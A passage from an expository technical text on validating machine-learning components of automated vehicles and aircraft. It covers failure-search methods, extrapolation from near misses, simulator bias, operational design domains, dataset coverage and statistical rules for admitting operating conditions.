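In 2,000 plain runs with random errors, the truck never collided. After 1,000 training runs, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS), which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous runs, caused nine collisions in 300. To avoid four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than its brakes allow. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

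Neither result is a failure probability, because both methods selected errors that cause crashes. The 2,000 plain runs produced no collisions, which puts the collision rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence for this manoeuvre and this model of the errors. AST tended to find variations on one pattern, and its collisions were far less likely than those from DiFS, although AST is meant to maximise likelihood.

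The estimated likelihood of a failure depends on the error model. Adding up the log-probabilities step by step treats each error as independent of the last, but real perception errors persist from frame to frame. The model may therefore assign a probability near zero to an error that stays in the same direction for two seconds, even if a real detector routinely makes such errors.

| Method | What it produces | Main weakness |
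|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | A failure probability | Needs about $100/p$ runs for an error of 10% |
| Importance sampling, including cross-entropy | A failure probability | Usually too low if the test neglects a type of failure |
| Splitting | A failure probability | Usually too low if a type of failure has no intermediate stages |
| AST | Failure sequences meant to be likely | May keep finding the same pattern |
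| DiFS | A varied sample of failures | Found few failures per run in the truck test |

The number of failures a search finds is a poor measure of safety. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 of these would prevent fewer failures than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

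### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and *extreme value theory* offers a way to extrapolate from one to the other. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies it to the time to collision (TTC) in simulated traffic. Engineers reverse the sign of the smallest TTC in each encounter, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash corresponds to zero. They choose a threshold, such as a TTC of 1.5 seconds, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts $y$ by which encounters exceed it:

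$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\xi$ come from the near misses. When $\xi = 0$, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. The probability of a crash is the share of encounters beyond the threshold multiplied by the formula's value at $y = 1.5$.

Suppose 10,000 encounters include 100 near misses, and the fitted scale is 0.2 seconds. The answer then depends heavily on the shape:

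| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated crashes per encounter |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 105 million |
| 0 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 27,000 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so the data can hardly distinguish between these rows, which differ by a factor of almost 4,000. More near misses would narrow the range.

Extrapolating from near misses to crashes fails if the two have different causes, however much data is available. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the underlying assumption, that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. This is plausible for human drivers who brake a little too late. An early application, from 2006, was to right-angle crashes at intersections, and researchers now also apply the method to sensor data from automated vehicles, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026).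 But if a car brakes in time for everyone it detects and not at all for the rare person it misses, its near misses come from late braking and its crashes from missed detections, so the near misses cannot be used to predict the crashes.

### Whether the simulator is right

All these methods estimate how often the car fails in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between a simulated estimate $\hat\theta^s$ and a road estimate $\hat\theta^r$ into three parts:

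$$\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r = (\hat\theta^s - \theta^s) + (\theta^s - \theta^r) + (\theta^r - \hat\theta^r),$$

where $\theta^s$ and $\theta^r$ are the true failure rates in the simulator and on the road. More simulated runs shrink the first term and more driving shrinks the last. The middle term is the simulator's bias, and it stays the same however many runs engineers add. A method that is 2,000 times faster just reaches the simulator's answer sooner.

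Some of the bias comes from the scenario frequencies. If people step out late twice as often on real streets as in the traffic model, the car in the earlier example will hit twice as many people as the simulation predicts. Liu and colleagues report that their simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), the researchers adjusted how often the simulated drivers make errors, such as overlooking a neighbouring car, to match real crash statistics. The close agreement is therefore partly a result of the fitting and does not show that the drivers would react realistically to an automated car.

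The simulated sensors are another source of bias, probably the more serious one for a learned detector. Liu and colleagues bypassed perception by giving Autoware the true positions of all objects, and Warner and colleagues replaced perception with random errors, so neither study measured a detector's failure rate. Feeding a detector simulated images would not fully solve the problem, since engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce. One also noted that a network may behave differently after engineers compress it to run on the car's computer.

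Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of such differences. They distinguish false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not occur in reality, from false confidence, in which the simulator hides a real failure. Physical tests have found both:

- In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers repeated simulated scenarios on a track. Of eight runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe and three were not. Of the runs that should have been safe, 93.3% were. In one of the "safe" scenarios, the smallest distance was 1.94 metres instead of the simulated 5.85.
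- In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), researchers disturbed the navigation of a small number of simulated and physical robot runs in the same ways. Simulation predicted 67% of the disturbances that made the physical robot leave its permitted area. Another 28 looked harmless in simulation.

Simulators also disagree. *SimFusion* (2026) compares a simple simulator with a detailed one and finds that they agree on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware and 62.3% for a second driving system. They agree mainly on scenarios where nothing goes wrong, and the simple simulator more often misses a failure than reports a false one. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether a simulator gets the failure rate right.

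### Correcting the estimate

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in three different simulators. This removes false alarms caused by one simulator's quirks. But it also discards real failures that only the most detailed simulator can reproduce, so the failure rate may be too low.

Engineers can instead compare simulated and real runs directly. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The data support only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails the check and its developers have to improve it. The check works because near misses are common. If the true failure rate were one in a million, 500 road scenarios would almost certainly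 contain no failures, so a simulator in which the car never failed would match them.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use paired runs to correct the estimate itself. They measure a quantity such as the smallest TTC in $n$ real drives ($F_i$) and in simulations of the same drives ($G_i$), then add $k$ further simulations ($G'_j$):

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j.$$

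With $\beta = 1$, this is the simulated average plus the average difference between reality and simulation, so a constant bias cancels out. If simulations are plentiful and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results, engineers need only $1-\rho^2$ times as many real drives as they otherwise would. That is 19% as many for a correlation of 0.9 and 75% for 0.5.

The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues say developers must examine rare extremes separately. If none of the real drives contains a crash, the pairs cannot show how far the simulated crash rate is from the real one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that trust in a simulator must also rest on evidence about its physical models and how carefully its developers built it. Developers who use simulation to claim one failure in a million encounters are relying mainly on that evidence, no matter how many simulations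 they ran.

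## Specifying the operating conditions

A failure rate holds only in conditions like those where engineers measured it. Developers therefore have to define the operational design domain (ODD) precisely enough that they can gather evidence inside it and make the system switch off outside it.

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), trace it to SAE J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers standard that defines the levels of driving automation. J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

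### Writing an ODD for a road vehicle

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for describing ODDs, sorts their attributes into three classes. The ODD of SMIRK, the experimental pedestrian-braking system, fits these classes easily.

| Class | What it covers | SMIRK's ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in place, such as road type, surface, junctions and structures | Single-lane rural asphalt |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, light, particles in the air, connectivity | Clear daytime weather |
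| Dynamic elements | Moving objects, including the car itself | No other traffic, at most one pedestrian, own speed up to 70 km/h |

The standard calls the conditions a system will really meet the *target operational domain*. On a country road these would include tractors, deer and rain. Nobody can specify them completely, so Cappi and colleagues treat the target domain as a superset of the ODD. Designers try to match the ODD to the target domain as closely as they can, and they have to make sure the system does not operate in the part the ODD leaves out. A narrow ODD needs less evidence, but the car will leave it more often.

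A designer can define the ODD by listing the permitted conditions, which excludes everything else, or by listing the excluded conditions, which permits everything else. Suppose SMIRK's designers overlooked smoke, and smoke from a burning field drifts across the road. An ODD that permits only clear air requires the system to switch off, whereas one that excludes only rain, snow and fog lets it keep running in conditions nobody tested. Listing the permitted conditions is the safer default, although it makes the system unavailable in harmless conditions that the designers forgot to list.

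Neither approach helps with an attribute that nobody listed. SMIRK's ODD permits one pedestrian and has no entry for clothing, so a road worker in reflective strips is inside the ODD under both approaches. Some limits also apply only to combinations of conditions. A designer may want to allow rain by day and dry roads at night but exclude rain at night, which separate lists for weather and light cannot express.

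### Two domains in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted J3016's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) but applied it to the learned part of a system, which it calls the AI/ML constituent. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA distinguishes this ODD from the *operational domain* of the whole system.

An airliner might be able to land either by following a radio beam or by using a camera and a network that finds the runway. Fog is within the operational domain of the whole system, because the beam still works, but outside the network's operational design domain (ODD), so the aircraft has to detect fog and ignore the network. The network's ODD also needs attributes that no pilot deals with, such as image contrast.

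Werner writes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that EASA gives only limited guidance on deriving one domain from the other. Werner's earlier thesis, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), proposes writing both domains in the same tabular language, based on ISO 34503. This would make entries easier to trace between the two tables, but engineers would still have to work out what each entry should be.

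EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, so it would not cover an aircraft that lands itself with nobody supervising.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the framework behind the proposal. Developers have to declare an operational domain and provide evidence that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably within it. The evidence covers robustness tests, performance monitoring, and the selection, labelling and representativeness of the data. Developers also have to explain the system's limitations to users and give people a workable way to override it. EASA suggests that authorities ask where the domain's boundaries are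 and what the system should not be used for. A flight school's head of training, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, also identifies the operational domain as one of the proposal's main subjects.

None of this is binding yet. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but it had not appeared by September. EASA has also drafted a third issue of its guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present, and took comments on the draft until 12 August 2026.

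### From the landing to the image

Cappi and colleagues translated system conditions into model inputs for a landing aid that uses a camera in the aircraft's nose to work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway.

*LARD* (2023) introduced a dataset of runway images and the *generic landing approach cone*, the set of aircraft positions and attitudes for which six numbers are within specified ranges. Three of the numbers give the aircraft's position relative to the point pilots aim for, which is 300 metres beyond the threshold (the painted line where the runway begins). These are the distance along the runway's centreline and the vertical and lateral angles of the path. The other three give the aircraft's attitude: yaw (where the nose points relative to the runway), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (the tilt of the wings). Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, revised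 the ranges for a new version of the dataset.

| Parameter | Original cone | Revised cone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) | 280 m to 6 km |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | −1.8° to −5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | −3° to 3° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | −24° to 24°; within 2.5 km, −18.5° to 18.5° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | −30° to 30° beyond 4.5 km; −15° to 15° down to 2.5 km; −10° to 10° closer in |

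At three nautical miles, the original cone allows heights from about 210 to 370 metres and lateral offsets of up to 390 metres on either side of the centreline. Its yaw range also implicitly limits the wind, because a pilot must point the nose into a crosswind to stay on the centreline. At 140 knots, a crosswind of about 24 knots requires a yaw of 10 degrees, so a stronger one takes the aircraft outside the ODD.

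Most of the angles became wider in Bougacha and colleagues' revision, although they describe it as tightening the cone. They also made the permitted roll depend on distance, because a bank that is normal five kilometres out is not normal just before landing. Cappi and colleagues measure distance from the aiming point, so their lower limit, read literally, puts the aircraft about 150 metres past the threshold, where the camera could not see the whole runway. The revised cone instead measures distance from the threshold and ends 280 metres before it.

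Cappi and colleagues divided the task into stages. A network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners, and geometry gives the aircraft's position from those corners. A detector alone can hardly tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so they required that the aircraft be in the approach cone of only one runway, that the whole runway be visible, and that it have the "piano", a row of stripes just after the threshold. Such restrictions must be reported back to the system's designers, because they reduce the number of places where an aircraft can use the landing aid. The original dataset covered only single-runway airports, whereas airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues.

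The third step was to turn the geometric ranges into properties of images. One matrix, $[R\,|\,t]$, converts the position $(X,Y,Z)$ of a runway corner into coordinates centred on the camera. Another, $K$, which contains the focal length, projects the corner onto a pixel $(u,v)$:

$$s\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix} = K\,[R\,|\,t]\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $s$ is how far the corner is in front of the camera. In an image 1,024 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 7 pixels at 6 km and about 140 pixels at 280 metres. The distance range has become a range of sizes in pixels, which engineers can check in any labelled dataset. Weather has no such formula, but engineers can translate it into ranges of brightness and contrast. Each range may need a distribution as well, which can differ between airports.

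To specify conditions on the content of the image, Cappi and colleagues consider which features people use to recognise a runway. The four-sided shape, the clear edge and the main markings are essential. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but the network must also work without them. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference, and cars or a central divider show that the image contains a motorway instead of a runway. The list depends on distance, because from several kilometres away the markings are invisible and a stretch of motorway can look much like a runway.

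The last step was to write requirements for the dataset. The images have to be a suitable substitute for what the camera will see, cover the whole ODD, follow the specified distribution of each parameter and have accurate labels. Labelling enough real images would have cost too much, so the developers generated most of them with Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. They therefore restricted the ODD to clear daylight, which meant that an aircraft could use the landing aid only in those conditions. A flight simulator has since made this restriction unnecessary, but Bougacha and colleagues kept it so that they could compare images from all five of their sources. Cappi and colleagues postponed checking whether the synthetic images are close enough to real ones.

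### Training images outside the cone

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues found that 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) were inside the original cone. They checked only the six geometric ranges because the dataset does not record the weather.

Cappi and colleagues had plotted the aircraft positions in the training set and found that they spanned the whole cone. This is consistent with 4,344 images being outside the cone, because a dataset can fill a region and also extend beyond it. The plot also showed only positions, so it would not have revealed an image taken with too much roll. Bougacha and colleagues describe one way such errors can arise. When a program applies several rotations in turn, a change in pitch after a roll also alters the yaw. This may explain some of the images outside the cone.

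Images from just outside the operational design domain (ODD) can be useful for training if developers include them deliberately. Bougacha and colleagues define an *Extended ODD* for runways where some parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. They trained one detector only on runways inside the ODD and another on runways from both the ODD and this margin. Of 8,178 test runways in the margin, the first detector found 57% and the second found 95%.

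The second detector had a lower mean average precision (mAP) inside the ODD, 0.63 compared with 0.70 for the first, because every runway it found in the margin was counted as a false alarm. A modified score, which counts margin runways as real wherever that raises the detector's score, was 0.70 for the second detector and 0.69 for the first. Position sensors have errors, so an aircraft that appears to be just inside the cone may be just outside it, which is a good reason to train the network on a wider region than the one in which the aircraft may use it.

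### Measuring coverage

The simplest way to measure how well a dataset covers an operational design domain (ODD) is to take one attribute at a time. Engineers divide each attribute's range into bands and calculate the share of bands that contain data. A driving dataset with fog only by day and darkness only in clear weather scores 100% on both attributes, even though it contains no fog at night.

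Counting combinations reveals that gap, but their number grows exponentially. Suppose the engineers of a pedestrian brake describe each encounter by light, weather, road surface, road type, car speed, and the pedestrian's distance, movement and clothing. With four values for each of the eight attributes, the number of slices is

$$4^8 = 65{,}536,$$

and a ninth attribute would raise it to 262,144. Showing separately in each of the 65,536 slices that the network misses fewer than one encounter in 1,000 would take 3,000 failure-free encounters per slice, or 197 million in all.

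Some slices are impossible, such as snow on a hot road. Cappi and colleagues also recommend looking for attributes that depend on each other, so that engineers can reduce the number of parameters. Engineers can also cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. Eight attributes with four values each have 448 pairs, and since each test covers 28 of them, a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. Such tests would have included the combination of darkness and reflective strips in which the Honda and the Mazda failed, if someone had listed reflective strips as a kind of clothing. They can still miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, and there are 3,584 combinations of three.

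A slice with just one image counts as covered, so engineers also measure data density, the amount of data in each slice. Dividing each of the six parameters of the landing cone into four bands gives 4,096 cells. The 7,868 training images inside the cone average about two per cell, and if they were spread uniformly at random, about 600 cells would still be empty. The images also come from only 27 runways. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together when they split the data for training and validation, because such images are too similar to count as independent. Cappi and colleagues note that thousands of images per runway add little variety, but a few dozen may miss the extremes of each parameter. They also found few images in which the runway fills much of the frame, so the data are thinnest when the aircraft is close to the ground and there is the least time to correct an error.

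How densely a dataset should sample each operating condition depends on how the data will be used. A dataset is representative if it covers the full range of each parameter and matches the specified distribution. If fog at dawn makes up 0.1% of driving, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten such images, far too few to train or test a network for that condition. Developers can collect extra images of rare conditions, but they must then reweight the results before using them to estimate an overall failure rate.

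### Conditions that resist specification

Dario and colleagues object to this approach because engineers usually turn to learned models when they cannot specify the domain well. If nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every image, it is hard to see how anyone could list all the conditions in which a network will recognise one.

Dario and colleagues reply that engineers can still specify conditions for the system as a whole, such as position, speed and weather. This is right, because an operational design domain (ODD) describes the circumstances of a task and does not have to define the correct answer. Engineers can specify a distance of five kilometres without being able to define a runway in pixels. However, the circumstances they can specify may not be the ones that determine whether the model is right. In Dario and colleagues' own test, the network was right almost as often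 outside the cone as inside it.

Specifying the operational design domain (ODD) by image properties such as brightness and contrast brings it closer to what the network receives. But these properties do not describe what an image shows, so a picture of a motorway can have the same values as a picture of a runway. Cappi and colleagues also require every parameter to be understandable to a human. This lets people review the ODD, but it leaves out any feature the network relies on that people have no name for.

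They also suggest learning the missing conditions from the model. Engineers can use explainability methods to find which features led to a detection. If the network relies on the colour of the grass, they can change the training data. If it mistakes motorways for runways, they can add motorway features to the list of those that rule out a detection. Each round improves the specification, but only for features and failures that the engineers have found.

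The objection therefore rules out treating the operational design domain (ODD) as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, but it is a much weaker argument against using the ODD to limit where the system may operate. A pilot can obey a rule against using the landing aid in fog, and engineers can verify a simple program that checks whether the aircraft is inside the cone. Dario and colleagues use such a program as the first of three monitors. The other two examine the image and the network's internal features for problems that the written conditions miss.

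## Measuring where the model performs well enough

The ODD describes where designers intend a model to work. To find the safe operating region within it, engineers divide the ODD into slices, such as fog at dawn, and test the model in each. If slice $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all encounters and the model fails in a share $p_i$ of them, its overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i.$$

The shares $w_i$ form the operational profile, which depends on where and when the car drives. Suppose a car's pedestrian-detection network has the failure rates below, and the manufacturer sells the car in a dry city and on a foggy coast.

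| Slice | Failures per 1,000 encounters | Share of encounters in the city | Share of encounters on the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.2 | 89% | 60% |
| Clear night | 2 | 10% | 30% |
| Fog | 20 | 1% | 10% |
| **Overall failures per 1,000** | | **0.58** | **2.72** |

The same network meets its limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters in the city but not on the coast. If the car stops using the network in fog, the failure rate in the remaining coastal encounters is 0.8 per 1,000, within the limit. This calculation assumes each slice's failure rate is the same in both places. If coastal fog is thicker than the fog in the tests, 20 per 1,000 is too low an estimate of the failure rate in fog, and engineers need to split the fog slice by density.

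Developers seldom know the profile exactly. If they know nothing about the shares, the total failure rate could be as high as that of the worst slice, so every slice has to meet the limit on its own. This requirement may also be justified when the shares are known. In the city, the average is acceptable, but a pedestrian in fog faces 20 times the permitted failure rate.

### Successes and failures in each slice

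Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate record for each slice. They count the model's successes $r$ and failures $s$ and turn them into three numbers that add up to one:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

Here $b$ is the belief that the model works, $d$ is the disbelief and $u$ is the uncertainty. The constant $W$ is 2. The uncertainty is 1 when there are no data and shrinks as observations accumulate. The estimated probability of success is $b + a\,u$, where $a$ is the base rate that engineers assume before testing. With $a = 0.5$, the estimate equals $(r+1)/(r+s+2)$, as if the engineers had added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

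Herd and colleagues applied this to the object detector YOLOv12, using BDD100K, a large set of labelled driving images. They grouped the people in the images by weather and time of day, and counted each detected person as a success and each missed one as a failure.

| Slice | Detected | Missed | Uncertainty | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
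| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

For fog at dawn or dusk, the calculation is

$$\frac{5}{24} + 0.5 \times \frac{2}{24} = 0.208 + 0.042 = 0.25.$$

This slice contains 22 of the 24,650 people, so it has almost no effect on the pooled figure. Herd and colleagues suggest either restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data there. The small sample still supports a restriction, because a 95% interval for the true recall runs from about 10% to 44%, well below the pooled figure. The interval would be wider if the 22 people came from only a few images.

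They also recombined the slices using their frequencies in the dataset and got 0.653 again, as expected when the frequencies and counts come from the same images. But the uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate, equivalent to testing on about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The recombined figure includes uncertainty about slices with little test data and about how often each slice occurs.

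None of these recall figures gives an accident probability, because they include harmless misses and count people in single images instead of failed encounters.

### When the slice is uncertain

Herd and colleagues intend developers to keep updating the record with data from the road, for instance by running a network in "shadow mode", where its output does not control the car. It may be uncertain which slice the car is in, so CUBICS calculates the probability of a slice by multiplying the probabilities of its conditions. If fog has a probability of 0.8 and dawn or dusk has a probability of 0.9, fog at dawn or dusk gets 0.72. This assumes the conditions are independent, which is doubtful for fog and dawn.

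Each observation is then divided among the slices. If a car is in fog with probability 0.8 and in clear air with probability 0.2, a miss adds 0.8 of a failure to the fog record and 0.2 to the clear one. The rule ignores the fact that a miss is itself evidence of fog. If the network misses 75% of people in fog and 35% in clear air, Bayes' theorem puts the probability that this miss happened in fog at

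$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.75}{0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.35} \approx 0.90.$$

The rule therefore assigns too few failures and too many successes to fog, which makes fog look safer than it is. The experiments do not show how much this matters, because they treated the slice of each observation as known.

Herd and colleagues tested how sensitive the estimates are to the base rate and to mislabelled conditions. Raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.217 to 0.283, but the clear-day estimate only from 0.6499 to 0.6503. To simulate mislabelling, they moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into other slices. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, rose moderately, while the fog estimate rose noticeably after even a little mislabelling.

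One per cent of the clear-day record is about 28 detections and 15 misses, twice as many people as the fog slice contains. Adding them to the fog slice would raise the fog estimate from 0.25 to 0.51. Despite this error, the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, because it depends only on the number of observations.

### A rule for admitting a slice

An estimate alone is a poor basis for admitting a slice. BDD100K's test images included one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. CUBICS gives a recall of 0.33 for that slice, and it would give 0.5 for a slice with no data at all. Developers can use confidence bounds on the success rate instead. If the requirement is a success rate of $R$, they

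- admit the slice if the lower bound is at least $R$;
- exclude it if the upper bound is below $R$;
- otherwise test it further, and keep the model out of it in the meantime.

For $k$ successes in $n$ independent encounters, the usual 95% lower bound $L$, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the success rate at which a result at least this good would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}L^{j}(1-L)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

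The upper bound works the same way in the other direction. With a required success rate of 99.9%, the rule gives these decisions:

| Encounters | Failures | Lower bound | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 99.40% | 100% | Test further |
| 500 | 5 | 97.9% | 99.6% | Exclude |
| 3,000 | 0 | 99.90% | 100% | Admit |
| 3,000 | 2 | 99.79% | 99.99% | Test further |

Two failures in 3,000 encounters is a lower rate than one in 1,000, but a system that fails once in 1,000 encounters could easily do that well by luck. The higher the required confidence, the further below the limit the observed failure rate must be. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss at most 0.2% of signs. In a test on 100,000 images, a detector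 exactly at that limit would miss 200 on average, but a detector must miss fewer than 149 to pass.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar three-way rule to whole industrial controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It deploys a controller if a conservative upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%, rejects it if the estimated probability itself is above 5%, and otherwise keeps a conventional controller in place. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers it deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method.

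Admitting a good slice takes more data than the minimum of 3,000 encounters suggests. A planning formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the number of tests as

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^2 \hat p,$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate, $d$ is the margin by which it must fall below the limit, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the network really fails at half the limit, this gives about 7,700 encounters. But its observed rate will be above its true rate about half the time, so it has only about an even chance of passing. For an 80% chance, testers need about 19,000 encounters and can allow up to 12 failures.

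### Testing many slices at once

If 100 slices are exactly at the limit, about five will pass by luck at 95% confidence, and developers won't know which ones. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) deals with this by dividing the permitted error among the slices. To be 95% confident that all $m$ bounds hold at once, developers calculate each one with an error probability of $0.05/m$. A slice with no failures then needs about $\ln(m/0.05)/0.001$ encounters to pass.

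| Slices | Failure-free encounters per slice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 7,600 | 760,000 |
| 65,536 | 14,100 | 923 million |

Going from one slice to 65,536 means the correction raises the requirement per slice less than fivefold. Most of the extra work comes from testing every slice separately. Developers can merge slices, but they then need a reason to believe that the model performs equally well in all of them, and the fog result shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

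They can also leave very rare slices untested if only the overall failure rate matters. A slice that makes up one encounter in 100,000 adds at most 0.01 failures per 1,000 encounters, or 1% of the allowance, even if the model fails every time. But leaving the slice untested does nothing to protect the people in it, and a thousand such slices could together add ten times the allowance.

### Estimating a boundary in continuous conditions

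Fog density and light level vary continuously, so any division into slices is somewhat arbitrary. A *Gaussian process* instead estimates performance at every setting from a limited number of tests. It assumes that similar conditions give similar results, and for each untested setting it supplies a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is larger far from any test. If the required score is $t$, the probability that the model meets it is

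$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - t}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity $q(1-q)$ is largest when passing and failing are equally likely, so its sum over all untested settings measures how unclear the boundary still is.

In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) chose each test to reduce that sum as much as possible. They added artificial weather to 7,481 labelled road images and required a vehicle detector to reach an F1 score of 0.65. Fog, darkness and rain each had nine levels, giving 729 settings, and each test ran the detector on the whole image set at one setting.

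In a smaller example with only fog and darkness, the predicted score at one setting after seven tests had a mean of 0.658 and a standard deviation of 0.078. The estimated probability of passing there was 54%, so the method tested that setting next. The detector scored 0.643 and failed, which also raised the estimated probability of failure at neighbouring settings.

The search stopped when, three times in a row, no more than 10% of settings had 90% intervals containing the threshold. With three kinds of weather, this took an average of 69 tests instead of 729. In 188 of 190 runs, the estimated boundary wrongly passed at most 5% of the failing settings and wrongly failed at most 5% of the passing ones. In the other two runs, the detector failed at only six and 13 settings, and the boundary missed one of them in each run. The search can therefore miss part of a small failure region even when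 few settings still look uncertain.

Li and colleagues also found that a boundary measured for one detector is unreliable for another. Using another detector's boundary gave the wrong decision for 34.5% of test conditions, compared with 0.95% for the detector's own. The detector with the best score in clear weather was the only one of three to fail in medium fog and full darkness. Developers therefore have to measure the boundary again when they replace or retrain a network.

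An F1 score of 0.65 is far from a success rate of 99.9%, and Li and colleagues do not settle whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on new roads. The method finds where performance drops, but developers still need the admission rule to check that performance is high enough on the side of the boundary where the model performs better.

### From the boundary to a failure rate

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, combined a boundary search with an operational profile. They used a flight simulator to test a network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft, varying the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. Their search alternated between settings where the Gaussian process was uncertain, settings near the estimated boundary, and settings where it predicted failures.

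The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, but these came from a search that deliberately looked for failures. Moss and colleagues assumed a profile centred on the normal angle of 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and more demands at short distances. Weighting the predicted failures by this profile gave a failure probability of 0.58%, so 999 images drawn at random from the profile would include about six failures. The estimate can be recalculated for another profile without new simulations, but Moss and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on which profile is chosen.

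The 0.58% is an estimate from the fitted Gaussian process and has no confidence bound, so it cannot satisfy the admission rule by itself. Developers also cannot rely on a count of the failures found in the search, because those tests cluster around the boundary. Jang and colleagues therefore measure the failure rate on a separate set of scenarios, drawn at random from the conditions expected in operation. Separate scenarios also keep developers from overestimating the region's safety, as they would if they drew the boundary around the tests that happened to succeed and then cited the same tests as evidence.

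### Finding weak slices automatically

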